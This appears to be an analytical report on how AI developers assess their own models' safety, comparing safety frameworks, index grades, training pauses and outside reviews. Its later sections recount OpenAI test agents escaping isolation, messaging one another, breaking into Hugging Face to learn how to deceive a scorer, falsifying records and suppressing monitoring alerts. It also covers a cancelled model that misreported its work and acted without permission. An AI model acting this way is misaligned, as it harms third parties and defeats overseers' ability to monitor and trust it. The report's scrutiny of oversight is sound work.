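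OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also act independently over long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability.

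OpenAI may have meant that when it wrote the rule. But if a safeguard becomes compulsory only once a model shows a certain ability, and the company can't reliably test for that ability, the rule may never require anything. A cautious company could assume that the model has the ability until a test shows otherwise. OpenAI instead assumed that the model lacked it, and no outside body had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

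Google's dispute that month was about whether it had to repeat its tests. On February 12 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. When asked again, Google said further safety evaluations had cleared the update for release.

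Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model before it was announced, which is plausible but unproven. A higher score on abstract puzzles does not show that a model has become better at making weapons, though a jump this large is a good reason to check. If Google's second answer is right, it did the testing but did not publish it, so outsiders had no way to know, which would be a less serious fault than not testing at all.

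xAI had a clearer rule. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that carry out tasks than in chatbots. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

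A single score of 49%, one point inside the limit, may be genuine. Many pollution readings in Gujarat also sat just below the legal maximum, but researchers could detect the false ones because they had hundreds of readings to compare with independent measurements. The 71.9% figure is stronger evidence, since xAI decided only a week after publishing its limit that the limit did not cover the model.

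Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. His account is not tied to a particular launch. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, and Gallagher does not identify any. Strict rules are supposed to protect testing from commercial pressure, but if Karnofsky is right, they can shift that pressure from the release decision to the judgement of what the model can do, which is harder for outsiders to see.

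David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

### Training pauses and withheld models in 2026

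Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary hostile to the company. According to the commentary, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Customers could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but they had to take Anthropic's word for when it had been ready and how large a lead the company lost.

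OpenAI's pause in August came after its models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI security engineer admitted that staff did not know about the escape until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the move to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

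OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the computing environments in which it trains and tests models, and to look for weaknesses by attacking them. It said that the stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring would add an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Staff would have to pause any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule, staff need evidence to continue, whereas with the flattery update OpenAI had wanted firmer evidence before it would stop.

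Outsiders could confirm the first of OpenAI's reasons, because Hugging Face had discovered and disclosed the attack, but only OpenAI held the preliminary evidence about Astra. The pause was also hard to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI had already resumed the training, under tighter controls, when it announced the pause.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In the models of AI races, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A two-week halt limits that loss, but the hold on the largest run was potentially a much greater sacrifice because OpenAI gave no date for ending it. The attack had also changed OpenAI's incentives, since another one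 could have brought lawsuits and regulation. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that a developer will stop because of a test result alone.

The clearest reversal of a planned launch came on September 28, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe.

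Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT‑6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where many developers expected major announcements. It cancelled the launch even though the timing must have made doing so more awkward.

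OpenAI faced a similar choice with the flattery update, but the outcome this time was the opposite. The model did well on measures that would have helped to sell it, but testers found problems with its behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI had promised that deception could block a launch even when other measures looked good, and in 2026 deception was one of its reasons for blocking one. One case can't show that the promise caused the decision. It also helped that the doubts were more specific this time, because they were based on test results rather than a feeling.

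Commercial motives may also have favored cancelling the release. Customers who hand over long tasks do not want a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also expected its next models to be even more capable, so it had less to lose by skipping this one. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that tests can stop a launch when customers would notice the fault, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the danger would not affect sales.

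OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, so the model could not harm customers. However, agents built on the company's earlier models had already entered sensitive websites without permission, including US federal portals and an Australian health database, so OpenAI had seen what a similar fault could do. Jain described the failed tests in interviews, and readers have to rely on her account.

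The cancellation also bears on the dispute over whether OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team. The company said in August that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Jain, the testers' head, later explained in public why the launch was cancelled, so the testers probably still had some influence over launches. The news reports do not say who made the final decision.

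When Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, the model could not have hurt anyone because it did not yet exist. But the danger from existing models was already real. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

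Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei called the delays costly, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches counters that the products bringing in revenue arrived on schedule. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock market debut. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

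Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, Ortutay reported. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them whatever they thought of the delay. The rise is therefore not good evidence that investors thought the delay cost nothing.

Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus on October 26 that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to investors. This claim is somewhat easier to believe than a company's ordinary statements because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But it complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and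 alignment are good enough to proceed.

The evaluators Anthropic has begun to bring inside the company could in principle check both. They could also check whether Anthropic follows its new rule to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so somebody has to decide which projects count as safety research. Amodei says the training delay will continue past January if the company is not satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic announces in January that training has begun, outsiders will know that the company is satisfied, but they will not know why unless it publishes its reasons or lets an evaluator do so.

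## Published safety promises compared with what companies did

Outsiders rarely learn why a developer released or delayed a model, but they can compare what it promised with what it did. As far as public documents show, the leading developers have done much of what they promised the US government in 2023. Four of them have since weakened the promise that could cost them most, which was to stop if their safeguards were not good enough.

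### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on safety tests. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

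In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes, and leaks and press reports did not count.

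The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the next five places after OpenAI, not necessarily in that order, and each scored at least 60%. The average is low partly because some of the other signatories build few models of their own, so the promises hardly applied to them.

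The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on the three questions, out of 30, that covered the subject. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points on these questions, and the other 11 companies earned none.

A company with good security has reasons not to describe it, and the signatories' promise to protect their weights didn't require them to publish how. Wang and colleagues accept this, though they argue that companies could reveal somewhat more without helping thieves. A zero means that a company has published no adequate proof. A full score doesn't show that a promise changed what the company did, because it might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment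 and what they changed because of it. Such reports would also suit later voluntary pledges, such as the White House Accord of September 2026.

Other promises are easier to check, such as the one companies made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China, now called Z.ai. Neither of those two had published one by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, since several competitors have published theirs.

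xAI did publish a framework and committed in it to sharing evaluation results. It then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. They also noticed a change in the framework itself. xAI's draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out.

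The timing looks bad, but it does not show why xAI made the change. xAI may have found that the threshold in its draft was wrong. If so, it could have explained the mistake and published a better number. It did publish its 50% limit on lying that month, so it was not avoiding numbers altogether.

Readers can see when a model card is missing, but they are less likely to notice when a company relies on tests of an earlier model, as Google at first said it had done with Deep Think.

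### How much a framework commits a company to do

A company cannot break a promise that is vague enough, so Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the twelve published frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if its provision was exemplary, with firm wording such as "we will" earning more than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

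Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and the median was 18%. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the version that replaced it in February 2026.

The criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what others already do. On risk analysis it would score only 28%. None of the twelve has a good provision to copy there, perhaps because the methods do not yet exist.

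All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. All twelve also scored zero on whether they commit to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This is consistent with the limits OpenAI and Anthropic placed on what METR could publish.

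Frameworks can also leave it unclear whether safety staff have any power. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove that power. But OpenAI's board can reverse the leaders' decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 90% for that too. Most of the twelve companies had no comparable check by the board.

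Vague wording in a safety promise can honestly reflect that nobody knows how to measure a danger, but it can also protect the company. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. This gives a company's lawyers good reason to change "will" to "may" in a draft, so the law could discourage the firm commitments that would make it useful.

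### Pledges to pause that depend on competitors

Safety frameworks are meant to be revised, so a revision is not in itself a broken promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for regular updates as a feature that companies' policies share, and a company that learns something about its tests ought to rewrite its rules. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies have sometimes weakened commitments without recording what they changed and why, which makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

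Anthropic made the most prominent change. In its May 2025 policy, it described its framework as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the February 2026 version Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, under conditions that depend on competitors. One of the institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

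OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow itself to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The institute's reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

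Companies have a serious argument for such conditions. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals take the lead, and the public may face the same danger from their models. The careful developer also loses money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. A softer rule might also lead to more honest testing, if Holden Karnofsky is right about the pressure Anthropic's original policy created.

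The argument is strongest when a rival is close behind and really is less careful. But a company that invokes the exception has to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial interest in judging them harshly. Outsiders then have to take on trust both the company's own safety and its opinion of the competitor's.

Risk can also build up across releases, even if every company judges its rivals correctly. Suppose a rule lets a developer release any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After eight releases that each add 10%, by any mixture of companies, the risk has slightly more than doubled, and nobody has broken the rule. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening where companies measure risk relative to competitors. Measuring each release against a fixed starting point would prevent it, although a company held to a fixed limit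 might again have to stop while others continued.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said, within days of each other, that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depended on several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping together under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and they did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

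Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down unilaterally anyway. A company can evidently be more cautious than its framework requires, so weakening a pledge doesn't prove that the company is acting less cautiously.

Whether a pledge is firm still matters to outsiders. Under a firm pledge, they could say in advance what should make a company stop, and could object if it carried on. They have no such basis when the company can choose whether to pause. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about convincing commitments, a company that leaves itself free to continue also gives its rivals less reason to slow down.

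### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from safety tests to whistleblower protection. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain results.

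| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No framework |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 16% |
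| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No framework |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and one passage of the index still gives it a C+. xAI fell further, from fourth place to seventh, but it also didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, so the reviewers had less to credit.

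The Future of Life Institute's recommendations are a better guide to what has changed. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Google DeepMind to publish a full whistleblowing policy and xAI to bring its draft framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A year later, Google DeepMind still had not published a full policy, and a reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". There was slight progress on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D in this area in either 2025 edition, according to the December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), but Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in July 2026.

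Because each domain counts equally, leaving out existential safety would also raise Anthropic's overall grade from C+ to about B-. Other domains include the military use of AI, watermarks and user privacy, which may matter greatly but are weak evidence of whether a company tests its models well. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

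Risk assessment is the most relevant domain for judging self-assessment, since it covers tests that companies carried out, not their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. The reviewers credited them with documented tests and serious elicitation. But no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model in the index made people better at causing harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also offered to pay outside testers, which the institute counts as limiting the testers' independence.

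OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That delay is a fair reason to criticize its testing, but no other company explained how its external tests related to internal use. Some of them may have had the same delay, or a longer one, and avoided this criticism because they didn't disclose it.

More often, a company loses points for what it doesn't disclose. The institute admits that it sometimes struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues face the same difficulty because they scored only the frameworks. On either measure, a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and may rank below a careless one with a well-written policy. The scores are therefore a better guide to the trust gap than to the danger.

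A company's score depends as much on the choice of standard as on the evidence. In an early comparison of company policies with a government list of good practices, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Stelling and colleagues later gave them 34% and 20%, using much stricter standards borrowed from nuclear power. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the companies got worse.

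Companies' rankings also vary between studies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit about how threats might unfold. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. But Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the top in the White House study, the framework study and the index. That agreement is more informative than any one percentage, though the three sets of scorers relied on many of the same public documents.

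Mistral objected to its last place in the index. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach of releasing open models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some force because one indicator rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have their own copy. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral many times about the survey and received no response.

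The graders have their own views on how AI should be developed. After the previous edition, Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. One indicator in the 2026 index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A developer that disagrees with the call can lose credit for that opinion, even if it tests its models well. One of the seven reviewers also leads Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

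SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third in its ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the averaged grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one reviewer's grades changed the result.

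## What outsiders found that developers' own checks had missed

A developer with a well-written safety policy can still miss faults, which outsiders sometimes find by testing the model or going through the company's records. In July 2026, Hugging Face found one because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results that August. Both relaxed some of the filters that normally surround their models, so the results apply to the models themselves, not to the products customers used.

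Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 surprisingly willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests for help with drug synthesis and biological weapons. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because, it said, the model was not at the frontier. That was a weak reason, since a less capable model can still help people it should refuse. But Anthropic's finding does not prove that OpenAI's checks had missed the problem, because OpenAI may have known about it and relied on its filters.

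Sycophancy is a clearer case. Anthropic tested for it and found some in every OpenAI and Anthropic model it studied except o3. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched its flattering update to GPT-4o a few months earlier.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's models did better on these questions depends on how much a refusal should count against a model, which each company normally decides for itself.

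Each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and OpenAI warned against reading the results as an exact comparison. A competitor might also want to find faults. But Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, even though it had no commercial reason to say so.

### Reviews by METR and tests by the British government

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly examine the company's argument and the evidence behind it. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4. It agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. In its review of the 2026 report, METR again agreed that the risk was low but doubted whether the models were below one of Anthropic's thresholds.

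Reviewers agreed with the main conclusion twice, which is mildly reassuring. Their agreement is weaker evidence about what Anthropic might have overlooked, because a reviewer who starts from a company's evidence can spot a bad argument more easily than a fact the company never recorded.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, in a full simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

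OpenAI had already warned that Astra might be exceptionally capable at hacking. The institute measured how often the model used that ability without being asked. Customers get the model with its filters on, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what they will experience. The figure is more relevant to OpenAI's own laboratory, where the company had also turned such filters off for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

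### How OpenAI missed its own agents' attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. It reduced their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 21 statement that it ran such tests in "a highly isolated environment".

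Five weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. It gives the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on a shared internal system, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around May 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
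| July 5 | A second alert followed the failure of the shared system | Staff found that agents had taken control of the system, shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew of |
| July 7 and 8 | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and within a day agents had found another way out | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
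| July 19 | A third alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and had contacted the FBI by July 20, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's statement of July 21 credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack but also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is true of the alert on July 19, but according to OpenAI's technical report, this alert concerned later activity in OpenAI's own network that played no part in the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is that OpenAI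 asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

After the agents escaped on July 8, OpenAI took twelve days to discover what they had done. The response to earlier alerts is more troubling than the delay. On June 27 the monitoring worked, and investigators correctly identified the cause. Somebody then decided that agents misusing a shared system was not a good enough reason to stop a test.

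On July 5 OpenAI's staff reacted much more firmly, taking the system offline, revoking the agents' credentials and reporting the weakness to the software's maker. But they restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found another previously unknown weakness. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents had not grasped that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

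None of this shows that a launch date or a competitor influenced the decisions. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and an on-call engineer may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test. There is better evidence that OpenAI monitored too little. After the attack, it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, it had a check that could have caught the attack but had not applied it to the agents that most needed monitoring.

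### Six days inside OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises. It invited them back for two more days on August 5 and another two on August 15, after they raised questions about the data and said it was incomplete.

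OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which it had added, and to events between June 26 and July 13. These limits excluded the messages agents had exchanged in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. Their report therefore contains little about how OpenAI missed the attack. Nearly all the public evidence on that comes from OpenAI's report, which the researchers did not see before publication and did not check.

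*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report, and gave a much fuller account of what the agents had done. According to the 91-page report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that were using the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined in.

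Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended, and agents given such tasks had started much of the cheating.

A model that works out how to deceive a scorer could spoil other safety tests too, whereas stealing the answers to one test spoils only that test. About 7% of the agent records that the researchers examined contained small falsifications by the agents, all of which looked like trials of a technique. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents were trying to fool, so an agent could have passed by cheating in a simpler way.

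Press accounts had also given a milder picture of the agents' intentions. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had records of what happened on its servers, but Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. They reached a less charitable conclusion, because in that reasoning agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

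The researchers depended on OpenAI for almost everything they used. They could request data but could not search the company's systems, and they could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 records it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. For the third, it gave them 1,196 records, selected because the agents had used the message board. The later set was much better for estimating how many agents joined the attack, because the search used for the earlier set would mostly find agents that had joined.

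METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed the team to quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions.

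Mother Jones argued that a six-day investigation that relied heavily on AI was not a complete study. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, a longer investigation with a wider scope could have examined OpenAI's decisions in June and early July, which matter most for judging the company's oversight.

### Using a model to investigate itself

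Three people could not read 1,300 agent records in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made mistakes, often buried the most important findings and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Their reports may therefore have made the attackers look better intentioned or better organised than they were. The researchers noticed no lies in the reports but doubted they would have caught one. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident,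 or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

Some findings depend less than others on the AI agents used for the analysis. To check how complete their data was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their records. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The conclusion about motive is less certain because it rests on interpreting passages that the analysis agents had selected and summarised.

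Developers face the same problem when they use their own models to check their work. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a review by Claude, and since the attack OpenAI has used its models to search its research network for weaknesses. OpenAI's use is easier to trust, because an engineer can confirm whether a reported weakness exists. When a model finds nothing wrong, a person can confirm that only by repeating the search, and repeating it with another model adds little if the two share blind spots.

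A model may also interfere with the checks. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI found the problem itself, which suggests that at least one of its checks was still working. A safer arrangement would keep the monitoring out of the agents' reach and have people review a random sample of the activity it clears.

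### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI broke a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

California's Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's report supports the allegation that it missed signs. It is harder to establish whether the company's statements misled anyone. That will depend on what it said and when, and on what the people who wrote the statements knew at the time.

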